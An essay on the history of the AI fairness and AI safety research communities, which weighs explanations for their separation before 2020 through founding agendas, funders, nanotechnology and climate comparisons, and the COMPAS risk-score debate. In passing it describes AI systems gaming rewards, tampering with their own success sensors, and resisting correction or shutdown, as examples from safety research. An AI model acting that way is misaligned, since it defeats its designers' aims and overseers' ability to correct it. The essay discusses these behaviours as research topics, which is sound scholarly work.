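# Why the AI fairness and AI safety communities stayed separate before 2020: the rival explanations and the evidence

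## The two communities and the rival explanations

Between 2014 and 2019, two research communities formed around the harm that artificial intelligence can do. The fairness community, which later writers often call "AI ethics", studied bias, accountability and transparency in algorithms already in use, such as software that scores job applicants, borrowers or criminal defendants. The safety community studied accidents, misaligned goals and loss of control in more advanced systems, most of which did not yet exist. Many of its members worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The two communities shared few people, meetings or funders, and observers have offered at least seven explanations for this. Some wrote after the public quarrels of 2023, which is a good reason to check their accounts against what people did and wrote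 at the time.

### What each community worried about

Moritz Hardt, then at IBM Research, and Solon Barocas, then at Princeton University, organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (Hardt and Barocas, 2014), pointed to "growing anxieties" about machine learning in commerce, employment, healthcare, education and policing. They were responding to a White House review of big data from earlier that year, which had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody meant them to. They asked practical questions about how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default") could stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and whether an outsider could test a classifier already in use for compliance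 with a policy.

Fairness researchers also did a good deal of technical work on how to define fairness formally. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) distinguishes individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, from group fairness, which requires equal rates of acceptance or of error across groups. Some of these criteria cannot be met at the same time, so somebody has to choose between them. For example, a lender that approves 60% of men and 60% of women has equal acceptance rates, but if a larger share of the women would repay, it will tend to reject a larger share of good borrowers among women than among men.

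Other early figures were the Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, who worked on such definitions, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who measured how often commercial face-analysis software failed on darker-skinned women. All three have papers in the *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). The data scientist Cathy O'Neil attended the 2014 workshop. She had left a company job in 2011 to study these questions, and she wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014) that, as far as she knew, nobody was thinking about them when she left.

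The safety community started from a different fear, which *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both argued that a machine far more capable than people could be catastrophic unless somebody first worked out how to control it. The central technical difficulty is value alignment. A designer has to give a system an objective, but people are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a very capable system pursuing the written objective may harm whatever the designer left out. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, took up the problem. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, recast the worry as research problems for ordinary machine learning, such as reward hacking, where a system finds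 a way to score well without doing the task.

The name "AI safety" was partly tactical, according to one long-standing member of the community. The Real Artificial Intelligence's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recalls that people worried about existential risk adopted the term around 2015 to make their subject respectable, since it also covered topics like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Fairness counted as a kind of "short-term safety" under this usage, although the author adds that the fields were almost entirely separate.

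### A short chronology

FAT/ML began in Montreal on Friday 12 December 2014, as a workshop at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop's entry in the conference's programme book (NIPS 2014) gives the place and date, and Hardt and Barocas's announcement has the same date. Andrus and colleagues say it began at another conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), probably because ICML listed it among its workshops the following year (ICML 2015). The organisers also called the 2018 edition the fifth in their call for papers, which fits an annual series that began in 2014.

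The later dates are easier:

- 2–5 January 2015, San Juan, Puerto Rico. Three weeks after the Montreal workshop, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, gathered AI researchers with experts in economics, law and ethics. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell, Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind all took part. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) has sessions on jobs, on how and when to build human-level AI, on a possible "intelligence explosion" and on legal liability, and none on discrimination.
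- 29 August 2016, Berkeley. This is the date on CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell launched the center to work on value alignment, mainly with a grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, a philanthropic funder, as Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, reported.
- 15 November 2017, New York. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google opened the AI Now Institute at New York University. In NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Whittaker spoke of finding the communities most affected and of strategies to "address these concerns right now".
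- 1–3 February 2018, New Orleans. Two learned societies, the AAAI and the ACM, held their first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).
- 23–24 February 2018, New York. The organisers of the FAT* Conference held its first edition and presented it as building on FAT/ML and several smaller workshops. The conference later took the name FAccT.

Each community had its own meeting by the first week of 2015, so whatever first kept them apart must have begun by then.

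### Four things "separate" can mean

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020), of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, listed FAT/ML, Russell's center and AI Now together as groups that a single "AI community" had set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society. A year later, Andrus and colleagues called the fairness and safety fields siloed and found little exchange between them. It would be easy to side with either view, since "separate" can mean several different things.

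The mildest explanation is that the two communities worked on different topics. According to Andrus and colleagues, fairness research was organised around the risk of inequality and safety research around the risk of extinction. But people with different topics can still work together all the time, as heart surgeons and anaesthetists do.

A shortage of joint papers is a stronger condition, and it can be measured. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of co-authorships were within one camp or the other, but their count begins only in 2020.

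The two communities did share some venues. According to AIES's *Program Guide* (2018), on 2 February 2018 the economist Jason Furman chaired an hour on value alignment, which included a paper by Ryan Carey on AI systems that might resist correction, and then immediately chaired an hour on bias and fairness in the same room. The conference's sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The Future of Life Institute had also co-sponsored a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS in December 2015. Conn's announcement, *NIPS Symposium 2015* (2015), listed privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the symposium's main topics. Sharing a room is only modest contact, however. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that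 share a conference but talk past each other.

Most of the literature is not openly hostile, though later readers tend to think of it that way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers they examined, published up to mid-2025, as disengaged from the other field, and fewer than one in a hundred as attacks on it. They define disengagement as deliberate refusal, but under their scoring, a paper that never mentions the other field gets the same score whether its authors chose not to engage with that field or had never heard of it.

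An explanation of one condition doesn't necessarily explain the others. Different reading habits might explain the shortage of joint papers but not the anger. A public insult might explain the anger, but it could hardly explain why one person studies bail decisions and another studies reward functions.

### The seven explanations

- Time horizons and threat models. Fairness researchers looked at harm under way and safety researchers at harm from systems still to come. They therefore worked with different threat models, that is, accounts of what could go wrong, by what mechanism, and who would suffer.
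- Funders. The two communities drew on different sources of money, and each source paid for its own questions, posts and meetings.
- Politics and class. Members differed in political commitments and social position, and so in which victims and which institutions they thought of first.
- Geography and social networks. Members lived in different cities and met through different friends and employers, so they had few chances to start working together.
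- Publication habits. Fairness researchers wrote for peer-reviewed conferences, while safety researchers relied more on preprints and blog posts, and neither group read much of what the other wrote.
- Personal hostility. Prominent people on each side disliked or publicly disparagd one another, and their colleagues kept away.
- Separate origins. The communities grew out of different older fields and had never been one group, so nothing had to drive them apart.

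These explanations overlap. A funder who cares about the far future will pay for research on it, so a difference in funding may result from the difference in topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention funding, political philosophy and disciplinary background as possible causes of the divide but test none of them.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to each explanation. The first, timing, is whether the supposed cause was present before the separation. The second, difference, is whether the cause differed between the groups, since a trait common to both cannot have divided them. The third, absence, is whether the separation was smaller where the cause was missing. The fourth, testimony, is whether people mentioned the cause at the time.

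To see how the rival explanations work, suppose two groups in one country study floods. One works on blocked drains and the other on the dam above the capital, and in ten years they write almost nothing together. A historian proposes that incompatible mapping software kept them apart.

The historian is right that the two groups used different software. Eighteen of the twenty dam researchers used one package, and all the drain researchers used another. But this difference cannot have started the separation, because the dam group bought its package in the fourth year, after three years without a joint paper. The other two dam researchers worked in a northern town beside drain researchers who had the same package, and wrote nothing with them, though two people are thin evidence. No letters from the period complain about file formats, and the first complaint appears in a memoir fifteen years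 later.

If the two northerners had written a dozen papers with their neighbours, the software might well have prolonged the separation, though it still could not have started it. The start of a separation and its persistence need separate explanations. An influence that arrived in 2017 can only have prolonged the separation between the AI communities.

The tests are not equally strong. If an explanation fails on timing or difference, that is almost enough to rule it out. Absence is harder to interpret, because people who cross between groups may also be unusually curious, say, or secure in their jobs. Silence in the record is the weakest evidence, because few researchers write down what they take for granted about class, and even fewer publish their dislike of a colleague. Even so, if nobody mentioned a motive until the 2020s, there is reason to suspect retrospective projection, which means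 explaining an earlier period by motives, labels or quarrels that arose only later.

The separate-origins explanation fits this scheme awkwardly because, unlike the other six, it doesn't require anything to have kept people apart. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces fairness research to a longer tradition of studying what algorithms do to society, and safety research to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk. If that is right, there is no split around 2015 to explain, because there was no single group to split. The puzzle would be why the two groups did not come together in the five years that followed.

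## Separate origins, and how other fields divided

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a critic of large language models, stated the separate-origins account most bluntly in July 2023, after two journalists asked her about the "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023), she objected that the word implies the two were once a single whole. She was not a neutral observer. In the extract on OODA Loop, a technology news site, she contrasts fears "inspired by fantasies" with "actual harms", but her historical claim can be checked separately from her views on those risks.

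People easily assume that the two communities share a past. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just started working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing.

### Two lines of descent

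The earliest source of fairness research that Andrus and colleagues name is a 1996 article on bias in computer systems by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined real systems and sorted the biases they found by whether they came from existing institutions and attitudes, came from technical constraints, or emerged only in use. They wanted people to judge a system by its freedom from bias as well as its reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

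Data-mining researchers took up the subject in 2008, when Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published a paper on "discrimination-aware" data mining. Software that learns rules from past decisions can also learn the discrimination in them. Removing race from the data does not solve this, because a postcode may carry much of the same information.

Lawyers came to the field through anti-discrimination law. In the United States, a practice can be illegal for its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate, and in 2016 Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst asked how far that doctrine applies to decisions based on data mining. Scholars in science and technology studies, who examine how technical work and social arrangements shape each other, criticised mathematical definitions of fairness for leaving out the court or bank that uses them. The news organisation ProPublica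 drew wide attention to the field in 2016 with its investigation of racial inequality in pretrial risk scores, but FAT/ML had started two years earlier.

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) begins its account of the safety community's separate origins with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work, including designing machines. Each generation would then build a more capable successor, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

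The idea later spread among transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human life and ability beyond their present limits. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in transhumanist mailing lists in the 1990s. In a 2012 essay, the historian W. Patrick McCray groups the promoters of artificial intelligence with those of space colonies, life extension and nanotechnology. All of them, he writes, believed in rationality, systems and control, and expected technology to improve society. Bostrom and Yudkowsky still expected enormous change but came to think it could end in disaster.

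They also drew on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose. Such an agent maximises expected utility, which means it weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. It may therefore have a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

Baum adds another origin, in ethics and economics. Frank Ramsey wrote on saving for later generations in 1928, and Tjalling Koopmans on the survival of the population in 1974. If all lives count equally and most lives are still to come, the far future matters a great deal. Baum noted the irony that the same principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias in sentencing and others to set that issue aside in favour of future generations.

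Andrus and colleagues tell a separate history for each subfield and cite no work in both. This is weaker evidence of separate origins than it looks, because they set out to describe distinct subfields and chose the works themselves. Four of the five restated the point in a companion article, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021). They write there that the subfields "lack a common origin", but cite their own earlier paper as the source. Baum's account is better evidence on timing, because he published it before the public quarrels of the 2020s. He based it on his reading and his dealings with both sides.

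### An older split inside AI

Baum's history describes one split, between people he calls "futurists", who want attention on radically transformative future AI, and "presentists", who want it on existing and near-term AI. Early researchers such as Good and Marvin Minsky expected human-level machines fairly soon. When those predictions failed, a minority carried on with human-level AI, but most of the field turned to narrow systems for particular tasks. Many researchers came to see talk of human-level AI as a threat to their respectability.

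AI research did split, decades before 2014, but that split was among people who were building AI. The fairness community does not descend simply from the mainstream side, since its predecessors include lawyers and sociologists. Most presentists were not concerned with fairness either. Baum counts among them the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about future AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars", and engineers who cared mainly about what their systems could do. Bender is right about the two communities, although the history of AI research as a whole is more complicated.

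### What each community inherited

The subfields' different origins could still matter in 2018 if researchers had learned from them what counts as a good problem. Dean and colleagues compare the two subfields on four points, roughly as follows.

| | Safety research | Fairness research |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a system good | It learns what people want by observing their behaviour | It meets an explicit standard for how decisions treat people |
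| Favoured mathematics | Mechanism design: choose an outcome, then set incentives that produce it | Classification: make a single decision about each case |
| How researchers agree on risks | Forecasts, mostly by technical experts | Debate across disciplines, ideally with the people affected |
| Response to failure | Design the system to be provably beneficial beforehand | Let people contest decisions, and sometimes refuse the technology |

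Their example is consumer drones. A safety researcher would ask whether increasingly autonomous drones, or swarms of them, might misread human intentions, and would try to settle this before anyone deployed them. A fairness researcher would ask whether the drone's camera recognises some people less reliably than others, and might conclude that nobody should use drones for surveillance if they made it too easy.

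The two communities also differed in training. According to Dean and colleagues, safety researchers deferred to eminent computer scientists, most of whom had little training in social science, while fairness researchers worked alongside people from law, policy, and science and technology studies. Andrus and colleagues find that both communities overlooked things. Safety researchers looked closely at society mainly where human survival was at stake, and fairness researchers could treat lending and pretrial detention as the same mathematical problem, although banks and criminal courts are very different institutions.

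These portraits are plausible, but they are composites drawn from published work. Neither paper measures what graduate students in the two subfields studied, and individual researchers must often have differed from the portraits. Dean and colleagues themselves say that the communities were young and their tastes not "set in stone".

### Nanotechnology, where there was a schism

Baum points to nanotechnology as an earlier case of the same division. He cites Cynthia Selin's *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007) for the finding that a "mainstream" majority of researchers wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term work rather than to possible long-term transformations. Selin's earlier article, *Time Matters* (2006), draws largely on 17 interviews and describes a clash between Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology", and his colleagues.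 Drexler thought twenty or more years ahead, while his colleagues thought less than five. His promises put pressure on researchers who could not deliver them, and Selin concludes that he lost his reputation and his place among the insiders because of the clash.

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, followed the American nanotechnology field from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, newsletters, congressional hearings and press coverage. In 1986 Drexler published a book about molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. The machines might bring abundance and much longer lives, or run out of control and reduce the Earth to "gray goo". He and his associates set up the Foresight Institute to promote the idea and its responsible development.

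For a while, scientists took part in the futurists' conferences. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later said that Drexler's ideas had drawn him into the field, gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. Scientists widened the term "nanotechnology" to cover almost any research at the scale of 1 to 100 nanometres, and they drew on the futurists' excitement when they lobbied for money. The lobbying worked, and in January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme worth billions of dollars.

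Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other technologies might wipe out humanity. The visions that had helped to win the funding now threatened public support for it. "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe," the biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that year. Scientists steered discussion of risk towards more immediate problems, such as the toxicity of nanomaterials. Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil still testified before Congress in April 2003, but no futurists attended the initiative's main workshop on social effects that December. By 2005 Foresight was playing down self-replication and talking more about near-term uses.

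The dispute over nanotechnology resembles the arguments about AI. Some people study a distant catastrophe and others a more ordinary present harm, and each group finds the other's subject either trivial or embarrassing. The press also contributed to the division. *Bounding an emerging technology*, a case study of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley, traces how popular science media turned a set of ambiguous uncertainties into two irreconcilable camps.

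The comparison with nanotechnology fails partly because the fairness researchers lacked Smalley's motive for pushing the futurists away. Smalley was building the technology and had a federal programme to protect, so he had reason to fear that talk of catastrophe would frighten off the public. His nearest counterpart in AI is an engineer like Ng. The organisers of FAT/ML had no comparable reason, because they were criticising the products of their own field. The futurists and scientists of nanotechnology had also shared a name, a conference series and a lobbying effort before they fell out, which makes their split a schism by Bender's definition. The fairness and safety communities had no similar shared history before they separated.

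The AI and nanotechnology cases are also not fully independent. McCray groups the promoters of AI with those of nanotechnology, and Kurzweil appears in both cases. Andrus and colleagues cite his 2005 book on the "singularity" among the sources of safety research. Some scientists may already have been inclined to distrust people who talked like these promoters when they first encountered the safety community. That distrust would be a cause of the separation dating from the 1990s, though it is hard to document.

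### Climate research, where the two sides get along

In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022), Vox journalist Kelsey Piper draws a more hopeful comparison, with climate research. She observes that climate researchers who study the present effects of warming don't tend to condemn those who study its long-term effects, and that those who model the worst cases don't call work on today's heat waves a waste of time. She suggests that AI researchers could coexist in the same way.

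If Piper's observation is right, a difference in time horizon does not by itself make people hostile. Baum mentions that climate change may get low priority because most of its harm comes later, but that concerns public priorities, not hostility between researchers. Piper's comparison provides less evidence about joint work.

Climate researchers, however, have an advantage that AI researchers lacked. Present heat waves and future floods have the same main cause, so measuring current warming helps test forecasts, and cutting emissions reduces the damage in both periods. In 2016, by contrast, making a lending classifier fairer gave safety researchers very little evidence about whether a later system would resist correction, and proofs about ideal agents did equally little for people who had been refused loans.

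Climate research also differs from AI in its origins, because the people Piper compares belong to one established science. Her example therefore cannot show whether their shared past or their shared subject keeps them on good terms. A better test would be two groups with separate pasts that came to share a subject, and the AI communities were close to that from about 2016.

### Once both worked on machine learning

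Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published a paper on equality of opportunity in supervised learning in the 2016 NIPS proceedings. Their criterion, a form of group fairness, requires that people who deserve a favourable decision have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. In the same proceedings, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan described a game in which a person and a robot both benefit when the person's goals are met, but only the person knows those goals, so the robot has to learn them.

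One of the first paper's authors had helped found FAT/ML, and one of the second paper's authors had just launched a center for value alignment. Both papers dealt with systems that can perform well on a stated objective and still fail the people they affect. By then the two communities shared a conference, a good deal of mathematics and at least one large problem.

Real technical differences remained. Hardt and his co-authors studied one-off decisions about individuals, while Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors studied a sequence of actions and responses. Dean and colleagues also point out that newcomers learn what falls within a field from advisers, textbooks and journals. Separate origins could have kept the communities apart in this way, but only if people kept teaching newcomers the division. The cause to look for would then be the teaching that went on while the communities were separate.

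The history of each community is also evidence against the idea that different backgrounds were enough to keep the two apart. Fairness researchers came from fields with little in common. In 2019 Selbst published a paper on fairness and abstraction with the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the sociologist Janet Vertesi and the technology scholar danah boyd. Safety attracted many philosophers and cosmologists, as Baum remarks, and they found common ground with machine-learning researchers. Separate origins explain why there were two groups in 2014, but not why a computer scientist working on fairness would write with a lawyer or a sociologist more readily than with a safety researcher who published at the same conference.

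## Founding documents: time horizons and threat models

The simplest explanation is that fairness and safety researchers worried about different things, and people usually describe the difference as one of time horizon. The best evidence for this comes from the research agendas that members of both communities published between 2011 and 2016, because their writers had to choose which problems to take up and sometimes explained why they left others out.

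### A biased mortgage algorithm in 2011

One of the earliest agendas, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, came from the safety side and opens with an imagined case of racial discrimination. A bank uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve, and a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet its approval rate for black applicants keeps falling. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. If the bank used a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. With a decision tree, an auditor might discover that the algorithm relies on the past addresses of people who grew up in poor areas.

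Bostrom and Yudkowsky list properties that such algorithms should have, including transparency, auditability and clear responsibility when something goes wrong. They complain that machine-learning journals neglect these properties. Their chapter came out in a handbook in 2014, but it was public by September 2011, when a blog post summarised it (Pendleton 2011, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*). FAT/ML, whose name includes two of the same concerns, accountability and transparency, first met three years later.

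After two pages they move on from the bank example. They write that a system that works across many unforeseen situations poses "a qualitatively different class of problem". The designer of a toaster can foresee what will happen to the bread. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, but they could trust it to steer towards winning positions. Someone building a general-purpose system cannot list the good behaviours in advance either, and so has to verify what the system is trying to achieve. The rest of the chapter covers this problem, whether machines could have moral status, and machines more intelligent than people.

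Bostrom and Yudkowsky described discrimination accurately and judged it the more familiar sort of problem. This is only one chapter, and many people who joined the safety community later may never have read it, but it makes simple ignorance a poor explanation for why the founders focused on other problems.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

In August 2014 the fairness researchers Barocas and Selbst posted *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (published 2016), which analyzes the kind of lawsuit that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had imagined, but about hiring instead of mortgages. They explain that an algorithm can copy prejudiced past decisions, and can also discover a useful pattern that turns out to be an old pattern of exclusion. The resulting discrimination is "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use", which makes it hard to find and hard to explain to a court.

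American employment law may permit much of the harm. Employers can defend a practice that has unequal effects if its results predict job performance, and data mining searches for exactly such predictions. Barocas and Selbst doubt that engineers can solve the problem alone, since there is often no obvious way to correct data that past discrimination has shaped. They call for re-examining what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. They also put their argument to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this law.

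### What the safety agendas left out

The Future of Life Institute followed its Puerto Rico conference with an open letter, which the institute says over 8,000 people have signed. A list of research topics went with it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided these topics into short-term and long-term ones. The short-term half covers unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, along with four technical problems:

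- verification, or whether a system meets its formal requirements
- validity, or whether those were the right requirements
- security against tampering
- control by people once the system is running

The long-term half consists of the same four technical problems again, for more capable systems.

Neither the short-term nor the long-term half of the list mentions algorithmic discrimination. The closest it comes is a warning that automation may widen income gaps "along lines of race, class, and gender", which concerns people who lose jobs to machines, not people whom a machine turns down for a job. Researchers were already working on discrimination by 23 January 2015, the date on the list. The first FAT/ML workshop had taken place six weeks earlier, and Barocas and Selbst had posted their paper five months earlier. The authors stress that their examples are not exhaustive, so the omission doesn't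 necessarily mean they thought discrimination unimportant. But it still counts against the time-horizon explanation, because a present-day harm is missing from a list of short-term priorities.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, does mention fairness. Early on, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) write that they "strongly support" work on fairness, privacy, security, economics and policy, then say that their own subject is "another class of problem", namely accidents. Near the end they list neighbouring topics, and under fairness they ask how to ensure that machine-learning systems don't discriminate. They cite six of the paper's 170 references there, including Dwork's work on formal definitions and the 2008 paper by Pedreschi and his colleagues. They also expect "fruitful intersection" between these topics and their own.

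This agenda is hard to describe as long-term. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could experiment on immediately, and thought that arguments about extreme scenarios tended to become too speculative. Their running example is an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going through it is quicker, or switch off its camera so that it no longer sees any mess.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas people may be unable to correct a system that directly controls an industrial process. Fairness researchers mostly studied systems that make recommendations, such as risk scores for judges and credit ratings for loan officers, who can in principle ignore them. Anyone who accepted the paper's remark as a general rule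 would have had a reason to give the fairness community's main examples low priority, even though those systems were already in use.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), another agenda from the safety side, also expresses strong support for research on fairness but leaves it out "for purposes of scope".

### Why one funder ranked social harms lower

In 2015, Open Philanthropy staff published a first survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The survey began with loss of control over advanced systems, followed by military uses, cyberattacks and surveillance. It listed social issues such as unemployment among the concerns that staff had "not examined closely". It named five organisations as examples of groups working on the risks, including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and none of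 the five specialised in discrimination. But staff expected that long-term research might also help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation's work on the subject, went further in May 2016 and focused on "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined this roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave priority to the risks that someone would misuse such a system or that it would cause a catastrophic accident. Karnofsky gave lower priority to harm from the widespread use of AI, such as unemployment and greater inequality. He expected such harm to develop gradually, so that people could respond, and thought it less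 extreme, less likely to be a global catastrophe, and somewhat less neglected.

None of the three reasons is simply that the harm comes sooner. Karnofsky did care about timing, and gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. But he added that he would still make the subject a focus area, with lower priority, if the chance were negligible. He chose the subject because of the size of the possible catastrophe, and timing affected its priority. He also believed that current AI systems posed few risks, which is the first claim a fairness researcher would have disputed.

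### "Near-term" as a label

Fairness researchers also spoke in terms of time horizons. On 7 July 2016 Crawford and Whittaker chaired a public symposium in New York on AI's social and economic implications "in the Near-Term". According to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium*, it was meant to address decisions due in the next five to ten years. The AI Now Institute recalls that 100 experts also met privately for a day to discuss inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. The symposium's report, published that autumn, also had "near-term" in its title.

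The New York organisers may have chosen the label partly to distinguish their workshop from the others that summer. The White House supported four, and the one in Pittsburgh was about safety and control. The following year, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017, edited by Selbst and Barocas) no longer mentioned a time period in its title. It covers much the same subjects as before, starting with labour and automation and then turning to bias and inclusion.

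The Future of Life Institute also reported on the first two White House workshops. It listed AI programs that predict who will commit a crime among the things to expect "in the near future", although American courts already had such programs.

### One risk score in two vocabularies

The best-known such program is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to courts to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and her colleagues at ProPublica published an analysis that compared its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher-risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low-risk.

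Northpointe replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the black defendants with higher-risk scores and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend. This is roughly the property called calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

Both sides' calculations were correct. Later in 2016, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that if groups reoffend at different rates, a score cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates unless it predicts perfectly. An invented example helps explain why. A score has two levels, and each of two groups has 1,000 members. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 20% of people with a low score are re-arrested.

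| | Group A: 500 re-arrested | Group B: 300 re-arrested |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 750 people, 450 re-arrested (60%) | 250 people, 150 re-arrested (60%) |
| Low score | 250 people, 50 re-arrested (20%) | 750 people, 150 re-arrested (20%) |
| Not re-arrested, but scored high | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Re-arrested, but scored low | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated. But Group A can average 50% only if three quarters of its members have high scores, and these inevitably include many people the police never arrest again. Setting a different cut-off for each group could even out the errors, but a "high" score would then mean a different level of risk in each group.

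Chouldechova's version of the result is a formula. Let *p* be the share of a group who are re-arrested, *v* the share of high scorers who are re-arrested, and *m* the share of re-arrested people whom the score missed. Then:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups, the group with the higher *p* must have a higher false positive rate. In ProPublica's data, *p* was about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the values of *v* and *m* given above, the formula gives false positive rates of roughly 45% and 24%, which are ProPublica's figures.

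A safety researcher could describe the same program without mentioning race. The court wants to know who will commit another crime, but nobody can observe that directly, so developers and auditors use re-arrest as a proxy. A system can predict re-arrest very well and still fail to predict crime. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and police catch two thirds of them in one neighbourhood and one third in the other. The re-arrest rates will be 20% and 10%. A perfect predictor of re-arrest would therefore rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, although both groups reoffend at the same rate.

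Amodei and colleagues call this a wrong objective function, one that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark would call it a failure of validity, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Fairness researchers had their own term, the "target variable". *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)*, a set of lecture slides from July 2016, warns that the right way to specify it "is frequently not obvious".

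The two descriptions also complement each other. Calibration and equal error rates conflict because re-arrest rates differ between groups, and according to the proxy argument, some of that difference may come from policing. If much of it does, a score calibrated to re-arrest is not calibrated to crime, which weakens Northpointe's defence even though the theorem still holds.

The safety description, in which the trouble is only a wrong objective, gives no particular reason to compare errors between black and white defendants, since a program could fail both groups equally. It also depends on there being a right objective to find, whereas Barocas and Selbst thought people disagreed about what fairness required. The fairness description covers little of what happens as systems become more capable. Karnofsky's example was a system that learns to tamper with the sensor that measures its success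 and to avoid being switched off, neither of which COMPAS could do, since it only produced a number.

### How far the threat models overlap

In the case of COMPAS, the two communities' threat models share much of the same mechanism. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harm that results even though the designer had a different aim, and they count "poorly curated training data" among the causes. The unintended discrimination that Barocas and Selbst describe nearly fits this definition.

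The two communities' work also overlapped on AI systems that experiment. One of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is safe exploration, or how a learning system can try things out without doing damage. At the 2016 FAT/ML workshop, Sarah Bird, Barocas, Crawford and two co-authors presented a paper on the ethics of AI systems that experiment autonomously.

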